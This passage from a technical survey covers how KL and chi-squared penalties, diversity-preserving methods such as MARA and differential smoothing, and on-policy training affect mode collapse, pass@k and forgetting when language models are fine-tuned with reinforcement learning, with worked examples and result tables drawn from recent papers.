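Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the idea to training on a fixed set of preferences. Their method, χPO, changes DPO's implied reward from beta times log z to beta times (z + log z), where z is the ratio of policy to reference probabilities. The new reward corresponds to a penalty that combines KL with half the chi-squared divergence defined above. χPO also clips extreme differences in this reward between the two answers in a pair.

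Adding the extra term to the KL penalty reduces how much a high reward can raise an answer's probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and beta at 0.1, the KL penalty alone allows an answer to become up to about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable as before. With the combined penalty, the limit is about 11 times.

Suppose the reference model gives probability 0.5 to a decent answer worth 0.5, 0.05 to an excellent answer worth 1, 0.05 to a worthless answer, and the remaining 0.4 to other worthless answers. The preference data include neither of the two rare answers, and the learned reward swaps their values, giving 1 to the worthless one and 0 to the excellent one. At beta = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty gives the rare worthless answer a probability of 0.94, and the average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03. Under the combined penalty, the rare worthless answer has a probability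 of 0.26, the decent answer rises to 0.72, and the average true reward rises from 0.30 to 0.36.

A stronger KL penalty would also help. At beta = 0.5, the optimum under the KL penalty scores 0.33, so much of the gap at equal beta comes from the difference in how strict the penalties are. Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no value of beta makes DPO perform comparably.

They also prove that, with a suitable beta, χPO's shortfall in true reward relative to any chosen policy π* is at most proportional to

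$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of preference pairs and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. C is 2 for a policy that always gives an answer with a reference probability of 0.5, and 1,000 if that probability is 0.001. Matching the second policy with the same accuracy therefore takes 500 times as much data. DPO's error can instead depend on the candidate policy that the data cover worst. The guarantee for χPO assumes that the candidates include the best policy under the combined penalty and that differences in implied reward are bounded. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of the true reward.

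A chi-squared penalty strongly discourages rare exploits, but it also discourages rare correct solutions. If a base policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, becoming fully reliable requires a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats but a chi-squared divergence of at least 999. The penalty therefore suits an unreliable learned reward better than an accurate checker on hard problems.

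## Checking for loss of diversity

A policy can earn full reward while no longer giving most of the different correct answers that the base policy gave. A chatbot then tells every user much the same story, and a hundred samples from a reasoning model are all versions of one attempt. The KL divergence does not reliably reveal this loss, so developers have to measure diversity separately.

### Equal drift, unequal variety

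In the example with answers A to D, where only A is wrong, every policy that never gives A earns full reward. The table compares four such policies with the base policy. Entropy is the average of −log π(y) over the policy's own answers, in nats. The last column is the expected number of different correct answers in ten samples.

| policy | A | B | C | D | drift (nats) | entropy | different correct answers in ten samples |
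|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.142 | 2.18 |
| tilted, beta towards 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.898 | 2.62 |
| even | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.934 | 1.099 | 2.95 |
| mostly B | 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.934 | 0.347 | 1.69 |
| only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.204 | 0 | 1.00 |

The even policy and the mostly-B policy have the same reward and drift, but ten samples contain almost three different correct answers under the even policy and fewer than two under the mostly-B policy. Making rare correct answers common also increases drift. The tilted distribution gives D a probability of 0.10, and raising that to a third adds another 0.241 nats of drift.

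Reverse KL doesn't distinguish these two policies because it is the cross-entropy (the average of −log π<sub>ref</sub>(y) over the policy's answers) minus the entropy. The cross-entropy is high when the policy gives answers that are improbable under the reference. It is 2.032 nats for the even policy and 1.280 for the mostly-B policy, and subtracting the entropies of 1.099 and 0.347 leaves about 0.934 in both cases. A developer who measures drift has already recorded each answer's log-probability under both the policy and the reference, so they can log the two parts separately without any extra measurement.

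### What to measure, and what each measure misses

Entropy per prompt is the measure that needs the least compute, but it counts wrong answers as variety. In the table it falls from 1.142 to 0.898 when training removes A, although the policy now gives more distinct correct answers in ten samples. Entropy also counts differences in wording. A policy that uses one method and phrases it in a thousand equally likely ways has an entropy of 6.9 nats, while one that uses three methods equally often, with one fixed wording for each, has an entropy of 1.1 nats.

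Counting distinct answers avoids both problems when software can tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers or molecules but hard for stories. For free text, researchers use substitutes, such as the share of word sequences that do not repeat, the average distance between embeddings of the answers, or a classifier's count of answers that differ in substance. These measures can disagree, so a developer's conclusion can depend on which one they use. In one experiment from *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with GRPO and a learned reward, then sampled ten answers to each test prompt. Word-sequence diversity rose from 0.413 to 0.497, while embedding diversity fell from 0.220 to 0.193. The number of substantively different answers barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96, with a standard error of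 about 0.25.

Damaged text can also score as diverse on word-level measures. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, asked a model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. After DPO training, the model kept reusing the same name for the doctor. Sampling at a temperature of 1.4 produced more variety, but also strings that were not words.

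Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, suits tasks with a checker. If a developer draws n answers to a prompt and c are correct, an unbiased estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 correct answers out of 16, the estimate of pass@8 is 0.767. Inserting the observed success rate of 0.125 into 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> gives 0.656, but this method underestimates pass@8 on average.

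For a single prompt, pass@k depends only on the success rate, so it can't detect a loss of variety among correct answers. All four trained policies in the table have a pass@k of 1, including the one that only gives B. However, pass@k falls when success becomes concentrated on fewer prompts. Suppose a base policy solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 0.30 and its pass@16 is 0.997. If training raises one success rate to 0.95 and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 0.475 and pass@16 drops to 0.50.

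This can happen when a model loses variety in its methods. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a model that prefers classical geometric proofs to coordinate geometry by 60 to 40. If training makes it use classical proofs every time, it will fail on any problem that needs coordinates, no matter how many times it tries.

At very large k, a model can also score well on pass@k by luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

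Two models can have the same pass@k but solve different problems, so *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) splits pass@k into two rates. The keep rate is the share of problems the base model solved within eight attempts that the trained model also solves. The exploration rate is the share of problems the base model failed to solve that the trained model now solves. Keep rates were only about 85% for ordinary reinforcement learning. That figure needs to be compared with the keep rate for a second run of the base model, because luck affects which problems the base model solves in the first run. A problem with a 10% success rate per attempt has only a 57% chance of being solved in a fresh set of eight attempts, even if the model has not changed.

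### Narrowing built into the objective

The tilted distribution determines how much variety a penalised run would have if it reached its optimum. Since the normalising constant cancels, the relative probability of two answers is

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude from this formula that the ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At beta = 0.001, if two answers are equally likely under the base model and one scores 0.1 higher, it becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. A learned reward rarely gives two good answers exactly the same score, so with a weak penalty the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one answer.

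If two solutions earn equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the base policy, and weakening the penalty by lowering beta doesn't change that ratio. For example, if the base policy gives one correct solution 1,000 times as often as another, the optimal policy will too.

When the higher-reward answer is less probable under the reference model, beta determines which answer the trained model prefers. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a choice between an answer with reward 0.75 and one with reward 1.0 that was 6.7 times less probable under the reference. The formula predicts equal probabilities at beta = 0.132, and in their simulation the preference switched to the higher-reward answer as beta fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

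Slocum and colleagues apply the same mathematics to disagreements between people. When a share p of raters prefers the first of two answers, a standard reward model learns to score it log(p/(1 − p)) higher than the second. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy's odds of giving the first answer over the second are (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power 1/beta. At beta = 0.1, an 80–20 split among raters becomes odds of about a million to one, and a 55–45 split becomes 88–12.

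With a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives a non-zero probability to every answer that the reference model does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this correctly and concludes that the penalty rules out collapse. But a non-zero probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, and an answer that unlikely will never appear in practice.

Many researchers blame the loss of diversity on the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss under GRPO to reverse KL being mode-seeking, which means it favours one peak of a distribution over covering them all. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this intuition comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple for its target. When a single bell curve is fitted to two separate peaks, minimising reverse KL places it on one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it across both. A distribution flexible enough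 to have two peaks can match the target exactly, so both divergences have the same minimum. They regard language models as flexible in this sense.

Replacing the reverse-KL penalty with a forward-KL penalty does not help rare answers either, because equally rewarded answers still keep their reference ratio at the optimum. In the four-answer example at beta = 0.1, B, C and D get probabilities of 0.571, 0.286 and 0.095, which are still in the ratio 6:3:1. This objection to forward-KL penalties does not apply to the method in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, which builds a target distribution over a group of sampled answers and approximately minimises the forward KL to that target.

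### Narrowing from sampling and from the path of training

Training can also lose answers that the optimum would keep. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, analyse a simplified version of training that draws one set of answers from the base policy and gives every answer outside it no reward. They describe a "selection bias", in which a correct answer that was already common is more likely to gain probability because it is more likely to appear in the set.

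In the four-answer example, 16 draws have a 0.3% chance of missing B, a 7% chance of missing C and a 44% chance of missing D. If the draws miss D, it gets the same estimated reward as the wrong answer A, and at beta = 0.1 the resulting optimum gives D a probability of about 0.000005 instead of 0.10. With 64 draws, the chance of missing D falls to 4%.

Gai and colleagues also describe a reinforcement bias, in which common correct answers gain more probability than rare ones even when every reward is known. This bias is weaker than it sounds, because the ratio between the answers can stay the same. When training removes A, B rises from 0.30 to 0.60 and D rises from 0.05 to 0.10, so B is still six times as likely as D.

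The path of training can narrow the policy even with exact gradients. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study gradient ascent on the expected reward for a policy with one adjustable logit per answer. They show that the ratio of two answers then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\pi(y_1)\,a(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\,a(y_2),$$

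where a(y) is the answer's reward minus the current average reward. While the policy still makes mistakes, every correct answer has the same positive a(y), so the more probable one gains faster.

We can solve this equation exactly for the four-answer example without a penalty. When the success rate reaches 99%, B, C and D have probabilities of about 0.88, 0.09 and 0.02. The tilted distribution with the same success rate would give them 0.59, 0.30 and 0.10. At a success rate of 99.9%, B's probability is 0.96. The checker rewards all three answers equally throughout, so this narrowing comes only from how training updates the policy.

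With a KL penalty, the narrowing stops at the tilted distribution, where every answer has the same penalised reward and all the terms in the equation are therefore zero. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable as long as the objective is expected reward, and that entropy bonuses and KL penalties merely oppose it, which is too strong for a penalised objective. But with a weak penalty, the narrowing stops very late. At beta = 0.001, B would still be gaining on C at a success rate of 99.9%. Random sampling also adds to the narrowing, as it did in Wang and colleagues' planning experiments.

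An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows how the result of training can differ from the optimum. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and rewarded any valid answer in the right format. The optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. At several values of beta from 0.001 up, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer. Most gave only 1s, which the base model preferred, but some gave only 2s. When two answers earn the same reward, the optimum never favours the one the base model finds less probable, so the runs that gave only 2s must have lost the 1s through sampling or optimisation.

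### Changing which answers the optimum favours

Slocum and colleagues give the two parts of the KL separate weights. Their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big],$$

and its optimum is proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>(y)<sup>β/α</sup> exp(r(y)/α). With alpha equal to beta this is the ordinary tilted distribution. A larger alpha flattens it by raising the probability of every whole answer to the power β/α and renormalising. The most probable answer remains the most probable, which ordinary temperature does not guarantee, because it flattens each next-token distribution separately. At alpha = 1, the learned preferences reappear in their original proportions, so an 80–20 split stays 80–20 if the reference is neutral.

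They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on a public preference dataset for 5,000 steps, using a version of DPO with separate weights. They report that this gives more varied chat answers for a given loss of quality than adjusting the temperature does. They also report better accuracy on hard maths problems when the model gets several attempts, and less overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. The best settings lay between alpha = beta and alpha = 1. Quality fell at larger values of alpha, which they suggest may be partly due to noise in the data. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and exaggerating the majority view somewhat may filter out careless ratings.

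GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), chooses a threshold for a good answer and picks as its anchor z the good answer in the batch with the highest reference probability. Every other good answer y then receives the reward

$$r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The added term exactly offsets the lower reference probability, so all good answers are equally probable at the optimum. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. In the four-answer example at beta = 0.1, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while C receives 1.07 and D receives 1.18. The changes are small because beta is small.

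Gai and colleagues' method, differential smoothing, subtracts γ log π<sub>base</sub>(y) from the reward of correct answers only. The optimal policy then gives each correct answer a probability proportional to its base probability raised to the power 1 − γ/β. If γ equals β, all correct answers become equally probable, as in MARA. The full method also adds a multiple of the log-probability to the reward of wrong answers, which discourages improbable mistakes. In practice, Gai and colleagues use probabilities from the policy that generated the samples, which they found more stable than probabilities from the base policy.

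Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer. If 12 of 16 samples are B, three are C and one is D, and each starts with a reward of 1, the rewards become 1.33, 5.33 and 16. The total reward for each answer is then 16. Training settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward. A lower limit on the share keeps the rewards from becoming extreme. With a limit of 0.2, C and D both receive 5.

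The table shows the optimum for each method in the four-answer example. Beta is 0.1 except in the last row, which has no penalty.

| method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reverse-KL penalty | 0.00005 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| separate weights, alpha = 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.471 | 0.333 | 0.192 |
| differential smoothing of correct answers, γ = 0.05 | 0.00002 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 |
| MARA | 0.00003 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
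| inverse probability scaling | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Separate weights and differential smoothing give nearly the same mix of correct answers here. But separate weights flatten the whole distribution, which also makes the wrong answer about 200 times as probable. The other methods depend on a reliable way to tell good answers from bad. If a flawed checker accepts a rare exploit, MARA makes that exploit as common as the best legitimate solution. Inverse probability scaling has a different weakness with graded rewards. If one answer is worth 1 and a hundred poor ones are worth 0.05 each, the best answer gets a probability of only one in six.

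### How well these methods work

When the task was to pick 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned the format and still gave both numbers almost equally often. The chat results are less clear. MARA with a reverse-KL penalty raised the number of substantively different answers out of ten from GRPO's 3.96 to 4.14, a difference within the noise, and MARA with a forward-KL penalty raised it to 4.62. Both versions also scored higher than GRPO under a separate reward model, but neither restored the base model's embedding diversity.

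Sinha and colleagues tested their method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which every problem has a known, finite set of valid answers, so software can directly measure the share a model finds. All the models had a KL penalty towards the pretrained model. Dividing by frequency raised the share of valid answers found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% for Boolean programs. These are the largest gains in any of the experiments on text models, but the tasks suit the method well because identical answers are easy to recognise. The result was also sensitive to settings. On causal graphs with a lower limit of 0.2, the share was 44% with groups of 16, 26% with 32 and 42% with 64.

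Inverse probability scaling preserves different answers but not different paths to the same answer. In a small grid with two equally rewarded goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7, a policy trained with GRPO reached both goals early in training but later stopped reaching the one with fewer paths. With inverse probability scaling, the policy continued to reach both goals but used only a few paths to each.

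Both groups also trained models to design drug-like molecules and counted the unique molecules that scored above a threshold. MARA produced 6,834, compared with 6,569 for the standard algorithm, REINVENT. But the number of structurally distinct groups, a coarser measure, was 59 for MARA and 67 for REINVENT, with standard deviations of up to 8. Inverse probability scaling raised the number of unique molecules from 5,695 to 7,371 on the same type of reward, and from 1 to 1,478 on a harder one. The baseline of 1 may reflect a weak set-up more than a property of ordinary training, because GX-Chen and colleagues' REINVENT runs produced 5,433 molecules with a reward of the same name as the harder one and twice as many evaluations.

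On maths problems, differential smoothing improved on GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points with one attempt (pass@1) and by 0.5 to 6.7 with 64 attempts (pass@64). Gai and colleagues found that a plain entropy bonus, applied to both correct and wrong answers, helps only on tasks with many solutions. It raised pass@8 by 3.4% on Countdown, where problems averaged 15.7 distinct solutions, and by 1.0% on a simpler version with 6.5. It lowered pass@8 by 6.0% on maths problems with 3.7 solutions and by 9.0% on logic puzzles with 1.5. Four tasks are too few to establish a precise rule, but the order is consistent with variety helping less when there are few correct answers to find.

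### Pass@k before and after training

Evidence that reinforcement learning reduces diversity predates reasoning models. GX-Chen and colleagues cite *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, by Kirk and colleagues (2023), as evidence that training on human feedback improves quality but reduces diversity. For training on verifiable rewards, Li and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues (2025), in whose work trained models beat their base models on a single attempt but often stagnated or fell behind when both got many attempts.

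In one comparison, Gai and colleagues measured how many attempts it takes for the base model to overtake a model trained with GRPO. The GRPO model led by 9.5 points at one attempt, 10.3 at 128 and 0.7 at 2,048, but trailed by 3.8 at 8,192. A model trained with differential smoothing was still 1.6 points ahead of the base model at 8,192 attempts. Few applications draw thousands of answers, so the GRPO model was clearly better for most users. The loss of diversity matters more for further training, which can only reinforce answers that the policy still samples.

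Li and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether a penalty preserves variety. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Bird, which matches the training data, and Spider, a similar benchmark from a different source. Before training, they drew eight answers to each prompt from the starting model. On prompts where at least six answers were correct, their method drops the reward and minimises a divergence from the starting model, using stored correct answers. On the other prompts, it trains on the reward without a penalty. They tried forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two. "Greedy" in the table means a single answer built from the most probable token at each step.

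| method | Bird greedy | Bird pass@16 | Spider greedy | Spider pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| forward KL on mastered prompts | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon on mastered prompts | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

On Bird, the reverse-KL penalty recovered a little over half of the pass@16 that GRPO had lost, without lowering greedy accuracy. This is good evidence that a penalty can preserve useful variety on tasks like those in training. On Spider, the penalty made no difference. When the researchers tested the same models on maths, the penalty was associated with a larger loss than GRPO alone. Average pass@k fell from 60.4 in the starting model to 52.4 with GRPO and 48.5 with reverse KL, whereas forward KL on mastered prompts scored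 61.0.

Training on maths also gave mixed results. For Llama, average pass@k fell from 55.1 to 51.8 without a penalty and to 49.6 with reverse KL. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it rose from 65.4 to 67.7 without a penalty and to 68.0 with reverse KL. Qwen's pass@64 on AIME 2025 nevertheless fell from 56.7% to 50.0% with GRPO and to 40.0% with reverse KL. That exam has only 30 problems, so the larger drop amounts to five problems.

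Li and colleagues attribute their gains to divergences that make a model cover all of the starting model's answers. But their method also selects the prompts that the model has mastered, rehearses stored correct answers to them, and leaves the hard prompts unrestrained, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence. Comparing it with a reverse-KL penalty applied in the same selective way would be fairer. A baseline may also be mislabeled, because code that puts k3 in the loss follows the forward-KL gradient at each prefix even when its developers call the penalty reverse KL.

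These results are compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' finding that a policy trained with a forward-KL penalty may not cover every good answer. Forward KL estimated from stored correct answers works like supervised fine-tuning on those answers, so it raises the probability of any that the policy has started to drop. But it does not make a rare answer more common than it was in the starting model.

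### Finding the cause in a particular run

A developer can test whether the objective explains a loss of variety, because samples from the base policy are enough to estimate the optimum.

1. Choose prompts that have several recognisably different correct answers, and draw a few hundred answers to each from the base policy.
2. With a right-or-wrong reward, keep the correct answers. Their proportions are the ones that the tilted distribution would have, whatever the value of beta. With a learned reward, weight each answer by exp(reward/beta) instead.
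3. Draw the same number of answers from the trained policy and compare the proportions.

If one kind of answer already dominates the base policy's kept or weighted answers, the policy that maximises the objective is narrow. A more careful optimiser won't help, so the developer has to change the reward, the weight on entropy or the base policy. When beta is small and the reward is learned, a handful of answers will carry nearly all the weight, which makes the estimate unreliable but is also a sign of a narrow optimum.

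If the base policy's answers are varied and the trained policy's are not, the loss of diversity came from sampling or optimisation. Larger groups, an earlier checkpoint or a stronger penalty may help. In the four-answer example, the noise-free path without a penalty gave B 88% of the time at a success rate of 99%, while the kept base answers would be about 60% B. A sample of 100 correct answers would be enough to detect this difference, because the standard error on the 60% would be about 5 points.

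## Predicting forgetting from drift

Forgetting is the loss of skills that a model had before fine-tuning. For example, a model trained to answer chemistry questions may become worse at programming. A general-purpose model has too many earlier skills to test at every checkpoint, so a developer would like to predict forgetting from drift on the new task, which can be measured without data from earlier tasks. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence between the base and trained models, measured on the new task's prompts, predicts how much a model forgets.

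### Two ways to teach the same task

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task, they trained some models by supervised fine-tuning and others, on the same prompts, by GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They used example solutions generated by DeepSeek R1 for maths and by GPT-4o for chemistry. They tested earlier skills with HellaSwag and Winogrande (everyday reasoning), MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (programming). They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot, to pick up a can in a simulator, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

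More training usually increases both learning and forgetting, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on earlier skills hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The fall was steepest in maths, where even small gains came with large losses.

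Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) that found a similar contrast. A model learned to navigate city streets using compass directions, and the test replaced these with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

### Two fits of different strength

Training language models hundreds of times is expensive, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a predictor of forgetting in a smaller setting, which they call ParityMNIST. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for an image of a 4. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising items of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digit task alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising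 clothing.

A quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96) across both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. In the language-model experiments, the same kind of curve explained 71%. Lambert's summary gives only the 96% figure, but the 71% figure is more relevant to language models. If forgetting varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, predictions from the curve would typically be off by 1 point with an R² of 0.96 and by 2.7 points with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

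The predictor is forward KL, KL(base‖trained), which is sensitive to answers that the model has stopped giving, whereas most training penalties use reverse KL. The direction mattered little in ParityMNIST, where reverse KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.93. Total variation, which measures how much probability moved between answers, had an R² of 0.80. Measures of change in the weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.58, and measures of change in the network's activations were about 0.55.

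### Choosing labels close to the base model

A correlation does not show that drift causes forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues changed the drift and kept the training method the same. They fine-tuned the ParityMNIST network on "oracle" labels, chosen to make it fully accurate with the least possible drift. As in the four-answer example, the minimum-drift solution comes from taking the base network's probabilities, setting the wrong digits' probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest. For an image of a 4, the oracle label is a mixture of even digits, while one of the ordinary label sets labels every even digit as 0.

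A network fine-tuned with supervision on oracle labels forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. In another test, a network trained on labels from a reinforcement-learning model matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. In this small setting, forgetting therefore depended more on the distribution the network learned than on the training algorithm.

### Why on-policy updates stay nearby

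Supervised fine-tuning can use answers that the model would almost never give, while on-policy training uses only the model's own samples. To test whether this difference explains the gap, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a simpler method that reinforces only correct answers used the model's own samples. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, which also learns from wrong answers, used samples from other models. Models trained with the two on-policy methods drifted and forgot less, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

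They also prove that an idealised version of on-policy training ends at the fully accurate policy with the smallest reverse KL from the base model. This version repeatedly samples answers from the policy, keeps the correct ones and fits the policy to them. The proof assumes that the total fitting error over all repetitions is finite and that the policies belong to a kind of family that neural networks do not generally form.

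Ordinary gradient steps keep the model fairly close to the base model, but they don't reach this minimum drift. In the four-answer example, noise-free gradient ascent reaches 99% success with a drift of 0.84 nats, while the minimum is 0.64. Supervised fine-tuning with D, the rarest correct answer, as every label drifts about 2.9 nats to reach the same success rate.

### A less regular relation

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) confirm that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but find a weaker relation between forgetting and drift. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval, MMLU or the Countdown number puzzle. They tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as one maths benchmark and two safety benchmarks. After training on MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B's average score on these tests fell by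 38.5 points with supervised fine-tuning and rose by 0.2 points with GRPO.

Most of their GRPO runs had a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler on-policy algorithm, also forgot little, although they learned less. These results are consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' conclusion that on-policy samples matter more than GRPO's other features.

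For the two smallest models, Chen and colleagues also report forward KL on the new task. In the table, "drop" is the average decrease on the other tests, in percentage points, and "self-SFT" is supervised fine-tuning on the initial model's own correct answers.

| model and method | IFEval drop | IFEval KL | MMLU drop | MMLU KL | Countdown drop | Countdown KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, self-SFT | 6.9 | 52.4 | 34.6 | 39.3 | 25.3 | 796.7 |
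| Llama 1B, SFT | 26.2 | 61.1 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 24.2 | 1,254.7 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 | −0.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, self-SFT | 3.0 | 25.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 896.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT | 6.2 | 47.8 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 29.5 | 846.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

The correlation between drift and forgetting is 0.52, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Llama trained on Countdown with GRPO had a KL of 70.6 and no forgetting, while Qwen trained on MMLU with self-SFT lost 14 points with a KL of only 3.0.

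Much of this irregularity comes from combining tasks on which KL has very different scales. Within each task, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. However, each correlation is based on six results and mostly reflects the gap between GRPO and the two supervised methods. The method with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six comparisons between self-SFT and SFT. A KL threshold from one task is therefore a poor guide to another, and small differences in KL are little help in predicting which supervised run will forget more.

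The self-SFT results also complicate the oracle experiment. Correct answers from the initial model represent the minimum-drift solution, so the oracle result would suggest that training on them causes little forgetting, but self-SFT did cause forgetting. The training set had at most five answers per prompt, and a model can learn those particular answers and stop giving others. This may explain the KL of 39.3 for Llama on MMLU, but it fits Qwen on MMLU less well, because the KL stayed small there. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting, so the samples do not have to be perfectly on-policy to prevent most of it.

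Chen and colleagues propose an explanation based on two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL when the model could represent only one curve. When it could represent both, reverse KL moved the new curve and left the old one almost intact, while forward KL shifted probability away from the old one. Even reverse KL began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from the model's starting point.

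*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves, for a two-mode model, that the optimum of supervised fine-tuning on new data alone eliminates the old behaviour. If a share λ of the data comes from the old behaviour, the optimum retains the old behaviour in exactly that share. For reinforcement learning, the paper assumes a target distribution that already includes the old behaviour, which a reward for the new task alone does not guarantee.

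### Drift on old prompts

Forgetting happens on old prompts, where a model can change differently than it does on new ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that drift on the new task can stand in for drift on the old task only when the two tasks are similar enough. They prove that, for a reward between 0 and 1, the old task's reward can change by at most √(K<sub>old</sub>/2), where K<sub>old</sub> is the forward KL per answer between the earlier and current policies on the old task's prompts. This bound has the same form as the earlier limit on reward gains. A drift of 0.02 nats allows a loss of at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, the reward's full range, so the bound guarantees nothing.

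Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on a sequence of five recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With standard reinforcement learning, the models severely forgot earlier tasks. GRPO's KL penalty, computed on the current task, did not prevent this and made the new tasks harder to learn. Luo and colleagues suspect that some earlier studies underestimated forgetting because they used old benchmarks that the models may have seen in pretraining. Their method, which does not require storing old data, discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, assuming that those tasks are sensitive to these weights. They report less forgetting with this method.

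### Other tests from 2026

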